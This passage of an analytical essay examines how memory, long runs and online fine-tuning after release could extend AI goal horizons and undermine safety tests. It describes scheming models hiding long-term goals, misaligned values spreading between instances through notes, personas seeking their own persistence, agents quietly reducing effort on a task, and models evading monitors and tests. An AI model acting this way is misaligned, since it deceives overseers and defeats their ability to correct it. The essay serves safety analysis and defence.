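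A company also selects between models when it compares checkpoints in A/B tests. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, and a developer who keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games for an advantage in the last one would have a better chance of being kept. Similarly, if a company tests each version on a fixed group of users for a month and keeps the one that people use most by the end, it favours a version that spent the first weeks getting users into the habit of using it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it looked at usage patterns as well as ratings in its A/B tests.

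Choosing which checkpoints to release probably affects the model much less than the updates do. At one checkpoint every five hours, a company makes at most about 1,750 release decisions a year, while each update draws on billions of tokens. Fixed regression tests like Cursor's also can't reward a model for its past effects on its users, because those users aren't part of the test.

The researchers found a remedy for their toy problem, called context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that a different agent collects the benefit of each investment. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen with plain policy gradients, although it stayed as high as 20% in small populations with very frequent selection. A company could do something similar by randomly choosing which version a user gets in each session. All versions would then benefit equally from any habit that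 one of them had built in users.

However, context swapping did not work in the researchers' simulated news service. In the simulation, showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the articles came back less often. Recommenders produced by population-based training changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary recommenders did. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% showed this difference, so a weak model may pass this kind of test even if a stronger one would fail.

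### Training without an end date

Carlsmith gives the example of training that runs from January 1 to July 1. Whatever rewards the developer chooses, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, or one month for an action taken on June 1. If training never ends, there is no such limit, because a later update could still reward or punish an action for its consequences, however late they occur.

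Even without a set limit, the incentivized episode can be short, because its length then depends on how the developer calculates rewards. In Cursor's loop, the credit for an edit depended mostly on what the user did within the hour, and running that loop for ten years would not by itself change this. But the developer can change how rewards are calculated at any time.

The length of the incentivized episode can even change after the model has acted. A developer could save this year's transcripts, wait to see which customers renew their contracts, and then reward the actions that came before the renewals. The incentivized episode for those actions would then be a year, though nobody had planned this when the model took them. But the old transcripts would come from an earlier version of the model, and Jackson and colleagues expect such data to make training harder and more likely to overshoot.

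An action can also affect later updates without receiving credit from them. If an assistant leads its users to write shorter requests, next month's training data will contain shorter requests. Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the period that training actively punishes a model for ignoring, and training on the shorter requests does not punish the model for having ignored its effect on them. To find the episode's length, a developer therefore has to check which rewards count toward the return for each action, as well as how far back the training data go.

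### Who chooses the training data

Before release, a developer can choose the tasks a model trains on, remove those that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that in deployment the data come from whatever jobs people give the model. The essay describes this as a new phase of post-training whose objective is to do well at those jobs. It compares the likely effects to the way some people become less honest when paid by the billable hour, or more manipulative after years in sales.

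One of the simulated users in *OpenClaw-RL* is a student who wants help with homework but doesn't want it to look as if an AI wrote it, so training rewards the agent for concealing its part. Many jobs last for weeks, and the essay also suggests that this may push models towards reasoning about the consequences of their actions.

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how data from users can change a model in ways its developer didn't intend. The April 2025 update flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that several changes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together caused this by weakening the main reward signal that had kept the behaviour in check. The offline tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing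 it three days after completing the launch.

The change is consistent with a short credit window. People rate an answer when they read it, before they can see how the advice turns out. Training on such ratings gives a model no incentive to protect the user's interests next month if doing so is unwelcome today. Deployment data can therefore favour shorter-term goals as easily as longer-term ones, and seems more likely to favour shorter-term goals when feedback is quick. Developers can counter this by repeating alignment training during deployment.

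### The pressure against sacrifice

With separate returns, online fine-tuning also penalizes any goal that reduces the model's present reward, and does so for as long as the system runs. Training before release couldn't do this for opportunities the model didn't yet have, such as writing to a notes file that exists only in the product.

The pressure weakens as the behaviour becomes rare. Return to the case in which one weight sets the log-odds of making a sacrifice that costs $c$. When the probability $p$ is small, each update lowers it by about $\eta c p^2$, which gives

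$$p_n \approx \frac{1}{1/p_0 + \eta c n}$$

after $n$ updates from a starting value of $p_0$. Going from 10% to 1% takes about $90/(\eta c)$ updates, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes about $900/(\eta c)$, because an update can only punish sacrifices that the model makes. In a real network, one update affects many related behaviours, so the actual rate could be faster or slower. A preference that costs the model nothing has $c = 0$ and doesn't decline at all.

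A model with situational awareness could deliberately earn as much reward as a short-sighted model, like the coin-collector that takes ten coins now so that developers won't train away its interest in later ones. Training would then not push the model to change its goal, so even constant training might not remove long-term goals. This requires the model to already have a long-term goal and understand enough to protect it, so it doesn't explain how training would create one.

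Training that never ends also makes such concealment less attractive. A scheming model benefits from waiting only once it is no longer at risk of being modified, and when a new checkpoint arrives every five hours, that risk never ends on its own. While the model waits, hundreds of updates aimed at other things could change its goal by accident. A model that understood this might give up on waiting, but it might also act sooner or try to influence the training.

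## Why would changes after release favour longer horizons over shorter ones?

Notes, long runs and further training can all change how a deployed system treats the future, but none of them clearly favours longer horizons. A summary can leave out an instruction's deadline or the whole instruction, and quick user feedback seems to favour short-term goals. There are two arguments for expecting change in a particular direction, the first about a model that reflects on its values and keeps its conclusions, and the second about which goals get passed on from session to session.

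### Reflection and value systematization

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The main human example is utilitarianism, which uses a single value, maximizing welfare, to explain most of people's separate moral intuitions about matters such as promises, cruelty and fairness. Physicists similarly came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

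Someone whose intuitions mostly concern the people around them can end up caring about people centuries from now, because the idea of welfare isn't tied to a particular time. Ngo imagines a similar change in an AI. A model might learn to value curiosity, access to more tools and resources because these helped it in training. It might then unify them into the goal of "gaining power over the world", which has no time limit. The result isn't always bad. A model that values obedience and human morality might adopt the goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting.

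According to Ngo, an agent that systematizes its values balances simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping the values it already has. Ngo gives no formula, but a rough sketch is that the agent picks the value $v$ with the lowest

$$C(v) + \lambda D(v),$$

where $C(v)$ is the complexity of the value, $D(v)$ is how much it conflicts with the agent's old values in the choices it has faced, and $\lambda$ is the strength of its conservatism.

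An assistant might learn to finish a report today, keep the tests passing this week and keep a server running until the end of the month. "Keep the user's work in good order" is simpler than these three goals together, and it has no deadline. If the assistant has never faced a choice with effects after a deadline, dropping the deadlines adds nothing to $D$, so the simpler value is favoured. If it has often had to stop at a deadline and leave things alone afterwards, dropping the deadlines conflicts with much of what it learned. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that developers train without memory and then give a memory after release, because its old values don't cover later sessions.

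But a value can apply to more kinds of situation without extending further into the future. For example, "Do what the user asks, honestly" also unifies many narrower values, and a model could hold it without having any goals about what happens after it has answered.

Ngo gives another reason to expect longer horizons. A model might systematize its values into the goal of getting high reward, but it's unclear what high reward means once training stops. Ngo expects further systematization to favour values that make sense in more contexts, which would move the model towards caring about real-world outcomes. Online fine-tuning would presumably weaken this effect, because the model would keep receiving rewards.

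### Would a deployed model reflect on its goals?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects that it would, partly because reflection is useful. An agent that is working out how to reach a goal sometimes has to ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and it can ask the same about its main goals. The essay lists four likely triggers:

- The agent's goals conflict. It may find that being helpful and being harmless require different actions, and rank one above the other.
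- The developer encourages it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company wants the model to have, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse those values after careful reflection.
- The agent meets a situation in which human preferences are poorly defined, so it has to reason about what people would endorse.
- The agent's picture of the world changes. For example, an agent that values the welfare of conscious beings might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist.

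An agent with memory can save any such conclusion, and if many agents share that memory, one agent's conclusion can affect them all.

These triggers make reflection more likely, but we can't infer much from them about its outcome. An agent can rank harmlessness above helpfulness without changing how far ahead it looks. It can also leave its values as they are and follow whichever seems more important in each case, as people often do.

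Carlsmith considers a model trained to collect coins that ends up with a tangle of vague impulses in favour of them. When it reflects, it might decide that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have adopted very long-term goals in roughly this way, by thinking about ethics. Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about AIs, because some people are not much inclined to reflect systematically but still do other difficult thinking well. People who do reflect often keep short-term goals. If a model's impulses mostly concern things within the episode, the goal it reaches by reflecting may be limited to the episode too.

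Ngo also warns against relying on the human example, because people feel the strongest urge to systematize in morality, and hardly anyone tries to unify their tastes in food. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, meaning less inclined to systematize, because human brains are much more limited in size and data and so need simplicity more.

An experiment from November 2026 gives some evidence on what models do when their conclusions persist. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. After adopting a version, the model wrote a handover message to its successor. Stroganov told the model to improve itself in a third of the 54 runs, told it to make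 itself happier in another third, and assigned no goal in the rest.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and remained stable as the prompts changed. Both Claude models chose to stop in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only 11% of runs. In one run that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds, it kept adding things like frameworks for calming a crisis. This was not systematization, in which one broad value would have replaced several.

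This is only weak evidence against the reflection argument. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behaviour, and did not measure the time horizon of the stated values. The models also didn't have months of real work to reflect on, and their weights stayed the same, so every round began with the same trained character. Online fine-tuning would remove that fixed starting point. Ngo suggests, for example, that if developers reward a model for accurately describing its intentions before a task, it may come to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify, and training could then build those into the weights.

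### Goals that get passed on

Long-term goals could also become more common without any reflection, by spreading from one AI to another as ideas do between people. Alex Mallen makes this argument in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). An AI with a long-term goal has a reason to make later instances share it, because they can then help achieve it, whereas an AI that cares only about the present session gains nothing from changing later instances' goals. Long-term goals should therefore spread further, even if both kinds start out equally rare.

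Mallen gives the example of an AI that, in some contexts, dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually responds in a small, short-sighted way, such as by replacing meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it leaves a note, in a memory that people can't read, to make later instances care more. Over many sessions, such notes could turn the dislike into a lasting goal, strong enough that the AI secretly tampers with the training data of future models.

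In May 2026, Mallen returned to the subject in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, which describes ambitious long-term goals as "sticky". Mallen argues that misalignment that spreads during deployment may need less capability than deceptive alignment, which is scheming that begins in training. A deceptive model has to get past most of its developer's training and audits, while a model whose goal will spread later may have nothing to hide during them, because the goal appears only in rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious task in the real world.

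The goal could then spread through a shared codebase or the public internet. More speculatively, an AI could run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company, and those copies might edit other instances' memory files or tamper with the servers that run them. Mallen thinks spread during deployment is the most plausible way for AIs to start working consistently against their developers in the near future, though still quite unlikely with the models of May 2026. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that even a model with selfish, unambitious motives could develop more coordinated, long-term ones this way.

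The argument establishes a motive to spread a goal, but the attempt may still fail. An AI with this motive may also have reason to be cautious, since a developer who finds a suspicious note may wipe the whole memory. Mallen notes that, by contrast, an AI whose goal is limited to its current task may take more risks, because it can't wait for a better opportunity. A later session may also carry out an instruction once without adopting the goal behind it. It would then have no reason of its own to pass the goal on.

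In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen discusses a related account of how selection shapes AI motives and concedes that it leaves out reflection. Selection and reflection could reinforce each other. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an agent that picks up a bad goal for certain contexts from its deployment training, turns it into a coherent goal that extends beyond the episode by reflecting on it, and then passes that goal to other agents.

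### When does a rare disposition spread?

Suppose that each session with some disposition produces, on average, $R$ sessions with it in the next round. If it starts in a share $p_0$ of sessions, then after $n$ rounds the share is about

$$p_n = p_0 R^n,$$

as long as it remains fairly small. The numbers that follow are invented. If 1 session in 1,000 has the disposition and $R = 1.2$, the share after 25 rounds is about 95 in 1,000, or nearly 1 in 10. If $R = 0.9$, it falls to about 7 in 100,000 and the disposition dies out.

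A small change in a system's design can determine whether a disposition spreads or dies out. Suppose a session with the disposition leaves a note 30% of the time, 20 sessions in the next round read the note, and each reader has a 20% chance of taking up the disposition. Each session with the disposition then passes it to an average of $R = 0.3 \times 20 \times 0.2 = 1.2$ sessions in the next round, so it tends to spread. If only 15 sessions read the note, $R$ is 0.9 and the disposition tends to die out. If each memory belongs to one user and serves one session per round, $R$ can't be more than 1, so the disposition can last but can't multiply. The main concern is therefore agents that share a memory.

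A disposition with $R$ below 1 dies out only if it stops arising. Suppose that deployment also produces it afresh in a share $m$ of sessions every round. The total then settles at

$$p^* = \frac{m}{1-R}.$$

If $m$ is 1 in 1,000 and $R = 0.9$, the eventual rate is 1 in 100. A developer who measured the rate before release, with no memory connected, would have found a tenth of that.

This arithmetic has no term for how long a goal's horizon is, so it favours long horizons only if they raise $R$. Mallen's argument gives a reason to expect that a session with a long-horizon goal is more likely to leave a note, but it doesn't show that later sessions will be more likely to accept that note.

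In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues measured acceptance directly. They put six coding agents to work on a shared project and gave one of them a system prompt that promoted an ideology and urged the agent to spread it. That agent could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted if its own memory file clearly advocated the ideology by the end. They had used an automated search to find prompts that spread well.

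Concern for whales spread easily among agents. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents set up a project on whale sounds and recorded it in their memories. The idea that AIs should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Both causes are long-term, so the difference seems to come from how harmful the idea was, not from its time horizon.

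When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest, the ideas usually did not get past the second agent. This failure matters more than the high rates in the easier arrangement, because a disposition keeps spreading only if the agents that adopt it pass it on. A short warning in the agents' prompts stopped almost all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

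### Grok and "MechaHitler"

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted Nazi references on the social network X and often called itself "MechaHitler". Mallen cites this as an example of an odd trait spreading during deployment. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the behaviour to a software update on the night of July 7, and Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The company removed the code responsible.

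The name then appeared in the next version, Grok 4. Willison (2025) reports xAI's account that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web, found the meme and gave that as its answer. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. The weights may also have contributed to the wider problem. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes Musk complaining that hours of work on the system prompt couldn't overcome the "garbage" in the underlying model.

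A trait passed from one version of Grok to another through text on the web, but the published accounts contain no sign that Grok had a goal of getting future versions to use the name. People spread the meme because it was shocking, and Grok 4 found it by searching for itself online. The episode shows how easily a disposition can spread through shared context, but it is not evidence that long-term goals spread better than others.

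### The spiral personas

Lopez (2025) documents a closer case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. From early April 2025, many ChatGPT users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a character with its own name and wishes. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas, after their obsession with spirals, and traces nearly all of them to GPT-4o. Users said the memory feature launched on April 10 had contributed, though the surge in cases seems to have started slightly earlier.

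CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that the personas involved their users in projects in about 30% of cases. The personas wrote "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", files for recreating a particular persona later or on another company's model. They also wrote manifestos, many explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models. They often wrote of the lack of any continuity after a chat as something like death.

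The content is long-term. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* takes such cases as support for Mallen's argument, because the personas that tried to influence other models valued their own survival or replication. But people did the copying, and the personas gave up nothing for it, so this is weak evidence of a goal about the future. A reply to Lopez suggests that the spread has a simpler explanation, because people who believed they were helping a sentient being in trouble would naturally want to post its messages. Lopez also thinks the pattern most likely emerged mostly without deliberate planning, although some cases look like the work of an agent.

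*Persona Parasitology* argues that a pattern of text reproduces, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. If personas that beg for continuity move more users to share them, that kind of text will become common whether or not any model has a goal about the future. Themes of consciousness, persistence and "resonance" also kept appearing in the *Mind Viruses* search, whatever the ideology, even though the search rewarded prompts only for how well they spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that models associate these themes with spreading ideas, and find that the themes aren't strictly necessary for spreading.

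This is evidence that selection can favour text about the future. The long-term goal, if there was one, was in the seeds and spores, and it depended heavily on one model's tendency to adopt the role. The phenomenon declined noticeably after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, even though a user campaign brought the model back within days.

### What works against longer horizons

Deleting the memory is the simplest way to limit this spread. With $R = 1.2$, a disposition that starts in 1 of 1,000 sessions reaches only about 6 in 1,000 if the operator wipes the memory every ten rounds. Mallen also suggests splitting the memory into several independent ones, running some instances without any, and returning to earlier checkpoints if the weights have been changing. A copy of the model without the memory could monitor the others, though it might miss a bad action that it would need the memory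 to understand.

Operators can also control which notes stay in memory. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that every persistent memory has some rule for this, even if the rule is to keep everything. Under a strict rule, a person has to approve each note before it enters the shared memory.

Further training can also remove long-term goals. A hidden long-term goal that rarely affects what a model does adds complexity for little benefit, so training may gradually discard it. Training may also make goals narrower, which Ngo calls "value concretization", the opposite of systematization. For example, a model with the goal of acquiring resources might be fine-tuned in a setting where money is the only resource. Pursuing money would then earn just as much reward, and if that goal is simpler, it may replace the broader one. The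 narrower goal doesn't necessarily have a shorter horizon, since a model could pursue money indefinitely.

A model can reject goals inherited from earlier sessions, as it did in some sessions of the experiment by Das and colleagues, where the three most harmful goals faded. But notes that look harmless are less likely to be rejected. When the researchers had a model screen each note before saving it, the share of runs in which clearly harmful goals carried over fell from 48% to 14%, while the share for goals that were unwanted only in context fell from 68% to 40%. A note about keeping a codebase ready for next year would look even more ordinary, so it may be even less likely to be rejected.

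A well-trained character may also hold up under reflection and new experience. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism about this and suggests that developers who update a model's weights daily could include a little character training before each release.

Models have been poor at long, secret plans, and this is the remaining obstacle. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that a misaligned goal would have to spread between instances mostly through text that people or automated monitors read. If it reached hundreds of instances over a few days, someone would probably notice. An early attempt to spread it might fail and still be detected.

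The seeding example shows why this is a serious obstacle. With 1,000 sessions per round and $R = 1.2$, a disposition that starts in one session appears in about 570 sessions by round 25. If each has an independent 1% chance of being caught, the chance that none is caught is about 0.3%. But the chances may not be independent, because a monitor that misses a harmless-looking note once will probably miss it again. Monitoring also has to cover the channel the agents use, and the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident communicated through a message board of their own.

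Mallen largely agreed with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, but expected that limited planning ability would soon stop being a barrier. Deletion and human approval don't depend on models staying bad at planning, as long as the models can't get around them, but they do make a shared memory less useful to the operator.

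## What do tests from pretraining and post-training still show after release?

A developer who cites an early test as evidence that a deployed system isn't scheming needs more than the test result. Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. At an early checkpoint, before the model had situational awareness, tests found no beyond-episode goal.
2. If the model had had such a goal, the tests would have found it.
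3. Training between that checkpoint and release did not add one.
4. Nothing that happens in deployment adds one.
5. So the deployed system has no beyond-episode goal, and therefore no reason to scheme.

Premise 1 records a past result, so nothing that a developer adds later can make it false. The other premises can fail, and their weaknesses add up. Take some invented numbers: one in five models of a certain type has a beyond-episode goal at the early checkpoint, and the test catches 90% of those and never flags the rest. A model that passes then has such a goal with probability

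$$r = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%.$$

If later training adds a goal with probability $a$ and deployment adds one with probability $d$, and neither ever removes one, the deployed system has one with probability

$$1 - (1-r)(1-a)(1-d).$$

With $a$ at 5% and $d$ at 10%, that is about 17%, and a perfect early test would lower it only to 14.5%. Past a certain point, a better early test adds little, and the argument depends on what the developer knows about $a$ and $d$.

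### Which premises each change weakens

Persistent memory weakens premise 2 in hindsight. A model's concern for later outcomes that was too weak to show up in the test can matter once many later sessions read its notes, as in the earlier note-leaving example.

Memory weakens premise 4 as well, because notes can bring in a goal that the weights never had. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, where several agents worked on a research task with a shared notebook. One agent worried that the task amounted to optimizing datasets to get around safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate alignment research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones, and wrote the decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same. The automated scores looked normal, and three days passed before someone noticed the slow progress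 and opened the notebook.

The incident shows a note changing what a whole group of agents worked towards. It doesn't show a horizon getting longer, because the first agent had a scruple about the task, not a plan for the future. Tests of single agents with empty notebooks could have measured how often an agent raises such a scruple, but not whether other agents would follow its decision.

Scaffolds weaken the same two premises. Developers test a model in a particular scaffold with a particular system prompt, and OpenAI found that changing these could alter the rate of one harmful behaviour more than 100-fold. This undermines premise 2, because a goal that shows up in one scaffold could go unnoticed in another. Premise 4 fails if agents pick up new goals during a long run, as some did from the message board in July 2026.

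Online fine-tuning weakens premise 4 but not premise 2, since later updates can't change how well the test examined the early checkpoint. Online fine-tuning effectively continues training during deployment, but without much of the evidence developers have for premise 3.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company rated its training tasks on whether they encouraged goals that extend into the real world beyond the immediate task, and on whether gaining power or resources would help a model earn reward. No task scored highly. The company also notes that training that rewards long-range planning for harmless ends could, in theory, generalize to seeking power. The rating could miss this because it covers only what the tasks reward. In deployment, users choose the tasks, so a developer can at best filter them before the model learns from them.

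The argument also has two gaps that are easy to miss because of its wording. One is that premises 1 to 3 are about a model, while the conclusion is about a system. If a long-term goal exists only in the notes, the conclusion can be false even if everything the developer says about the weights is true.

The other gap is that the meaning of "beyond-episode" can change. If a company starts training its agent on the outcomes of year-long lawsuits, the conclusion could remain true even as the agent's horizon grows from a day to a year. To avoid this, a developer could state the result in calendar time, for example as a limit on how much the model cares about anything more than a day away.

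### What each kind of evidence is still worth

| Evidence | After adding memory | After changing the scaffold | After online fine-tuning | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off tests on an early checkpoint | Weaker, because a slight concern for the future can now matter and the test included no notes | Weaker, because a long run offers more to gain than a short test did | Weaker with further updates, because the deployed model is a descendant of the tested one | A limit on the early model's concern for the future, at the stakes tested |
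| Behaviour tests after post-training | Good for sessions with similar memory | Good for the scaffold tested | Good for the old weights, and partly for weights that behave almost the same | Any bad behaviour found, and good behaviour under similar conditions |
| Tests of internals | The tool still fits the weights, but long notes may cause activity it wasn't built for | As for memory, with long or unusual contexts | The tool may no longer read what it used to | Measurements of the tested weights |
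| Tests of how readily the model takes up long-term goals | Still useful, because they can measure its response to notes | Useful if they included other agents' messages | Less useful, because training can change the tendency itself | A rough guide to the risk of later change |

Test results still apply to the weights that were tested. If a system has gained only a notes file since then, it still runs on the tested checkpoint, and deleting the file restores the tested system. If the weights have changed, the only simple way to undo the change is to return to an old checkpoint, which discards everything the model has learned since.

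If a change is bounded, a developer can still draw a bounded conclusion. Let $P_{\text{old}}(A)$ be the probability that the tested model's next step falls in some set $A$, and suppose that for every input and every $A$ the updated model satisfies

$$|P_{\text{new}}(A) - P_{\text{old}}(A)| \le \varepsilon.$$

If the tested model chose the later reward at most 0.1% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%, the updated model chooses it at most 0.6% of the time. That would be reassuring for a single answer, but over a run of $T$ steps the differences can add up to as much as $T\varepsilon$. This reaches 100% after 200 steps, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. A developer may therefore be able to tolerate this much drift in a chatbot but have no guarantee about how an agent will behave over a long run.

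In practice, nobody can check $\varepsilon$ for every input. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the tested state and retesting them automatically if they drift too far. It notes that such proposals are not fully developed.

Measuring how far the weights have moved is a poor substitute, because training a model on one behaviour can change others. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, gives two examples from ordinary fine-tuning. Rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often, and training on specific kinds of misbehaviour made models misbehave much more widely.

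Testing a model's internals might detect such changes early. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares behavioural testing to a driving test for a car that keeps rebuilding its own engine. If researchers had identified 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might find a change before it affected the model's behaviour. But current methods describe a fixed model and don't yet track how its features change as it learns.

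Developers have fewer tools for measuring goal horizons, but they could start with the direction that separates short-term from long-term answers in Qwen3-32B. If the weights are frozen, a developer could track activity along such a direction in live sessions as the model's notes accumulate. After fine-tuning, they would first have to check that the direction still separates the two kinds of answer. Even then, the measurement might not reveal the model's goals, because a model can give a long-term answer without having a long-term goal.

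Developers learn more from a post-training behaviour test when the model fails it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. A developer who sees this knows that the model can act on consequences beyond its immediate task, at least in that setting. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the developer learns much less about what the model would do in sessions with different notes or tools.

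Tests of how readily a model takes up long-term goals are still somewhat useful after release because they measure how the model responds to change. In the two-session memory experiment, for example, some models were far more likely than others to pass on a goal when the prompt gave them only values. Two models that show equally little concern for the future with an empty memory could still differ in this way.

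Anthropic has similar evidence about training. It reported that when its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, small changes to its normal methods did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a summary of the company's next risk report, says that by August the Hugging Face incident had made Anthropic less confident in this kind of evidence.

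### Why the early test can't be repeated

The early test is valuable because the model didn't yet know enough about its situation to see a reason for hiding its preference. A developer who has kept that checkpoint can test it again a year later, with larger stakes or with a notes file, and repair some of the damage to premise 2. (This assumes that such an early model can make sense of a notes file.)

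Retesting the old checkpoint does not help with premise 4. Memory, long runs and online fine-tuning act on a model that has finished post-training and usually knows it is an AI model in use. So a developer can measure their effects only in a model that is already situationally aware and may know why someone is offering it the choice.

How much this matters depends on how often such a model hides its preference. In the invented example, the early test caught 90% of models with a beyond-episode goal, and passing it lowered the probability of such a goal from 20% to 2.4%. If the same test catches only 20% of situationally aware models with such a goal, passing it lowers the probability from 20% to 17%. The models that developers most need to catch are also likely to hide their preferences most often, because a model that has come to care a great deal about next year has more to lose if developers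 find out.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools indicated Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing this down. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The two figures come from different models and different tests, so they don't show a trend.

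A model may behave the same way even when it suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview to treat scenarios as more realistic, risky behaviour did not increase. The company also examined records of real internal use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested. This evidence is a good reason not to dismiss late tests, but it covers the model at one point in time, and deployment could change how the model responds to tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model that learns from its users might come to recognize formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously. Frequent retesting could make this worse, since the model may also learn from the tests.

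For now, the main reason to trust late tests is that models seem to be bad at keeping secrets. This is the central claim of Anthropic's August report, and many of the report's other conclusions depend on it. If models can't easily hide misalignment, failing to find any is evidence that there is little. OpenAI was less confident about GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reported that the company wrote "we would likely be unable to catch it" if the model secretly underperformed on purpose. A model could also deceive testers by turning down a larger, later reward to look short-sighted, which seems no harder than underperforming on purpose.

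### The last word in shaping a model

The early test is one example of safety work no longer coming last. Until now, safety training and testing have come after nearly everything else that shapes a model, so developers could correct what came before. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety work. Developers lose that advantage when a system keeps learning after release, because what it learns on the job comes after their training and testing.

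Learning after release could also weaken precautions taken during training, such as leaving descriptions of scheming strategies out of the pretraining data. A system without lasting memory can pick up only a limited amount of this material in one context, but a system that keeps learning can accumulate it, along with details of the latest monitoring. A developer who delayed a model's situational awareness could therefore lose that benefit after release.

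Monitors lose some of their value too. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers set up monitors using tests of the released checkpoint, which assumes the system won't change. The monitor might keep flagging things the system has since learned to do properly, and miss new failures. If the system can see the monitor's results and learn from them, it may also learn to get past the monitor.

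Audits also become harder, because automated tools can put a model through thousands of scenarios, but a deployed system may carry months of memories into each one. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports Mallen's point that a developer could invent a memory of the right size, but would struggle to imitate the chains of cause and effect that link real memories. For example, a note from March might matter only because of a failure in January and a workaround in February.

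Developers can recover part of the advantage. They could delay each weight update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on. They could also keep continually learning agents inside the company and release fixed snapshots after thorough tests, an approach the essay considers plausible. Customers would then get a checkpoint much like today's, and most of the uncertainty would concern the company's internal agents.

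### Does readable memory keep the tests usable?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so CodeBot gradually learns to give in when someone objects. The report on its refusals is then out of date, even though no one has attacked it. The Initiative argues that an evaluation of such a system becomes less accurate over time.

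That argument is about weights. The piece explicitly sets aside memory and document retrieval, because a developer can simply delete a harmful document.

Pacchiardi and colleagues extend the argument to text. They describe a system by its internal state $z_{s,t}$ after turn $t$ of session $s$, which includes its memories as well as its weights. Its answer to an input $x$ comes from the distribution

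$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x).$$

In a frozen system the state never changes, so one thorough test applies to every user and every date. Adding memory ends this, even if the weights stay fixed, because two users can then get different answers to the same question. Stored text also affects what the system retrieves, and can reinforce itself. The system might then settle into one of several stable patterns. Even if every trial run ends in a harmless pattern, there could be a harmful one that the trials never reached.

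*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* accepts that testing will get harder but is cautiously optimistic about text-based memory, as long as something limits how far the system can move from the tested checkpoint. Even audits that don't imitate deployment might then be good enough. Monitors can also read the agent's notes, and a filter can screen what the agent kept. A commenter on the essay suggests that an agent's choices about what to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because those choices are harder to fake.

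Even before persistent memory, users were building scaffolds that no developer had tested, so premise 2 was already weaker than it looked. Memory could still weaken it further.

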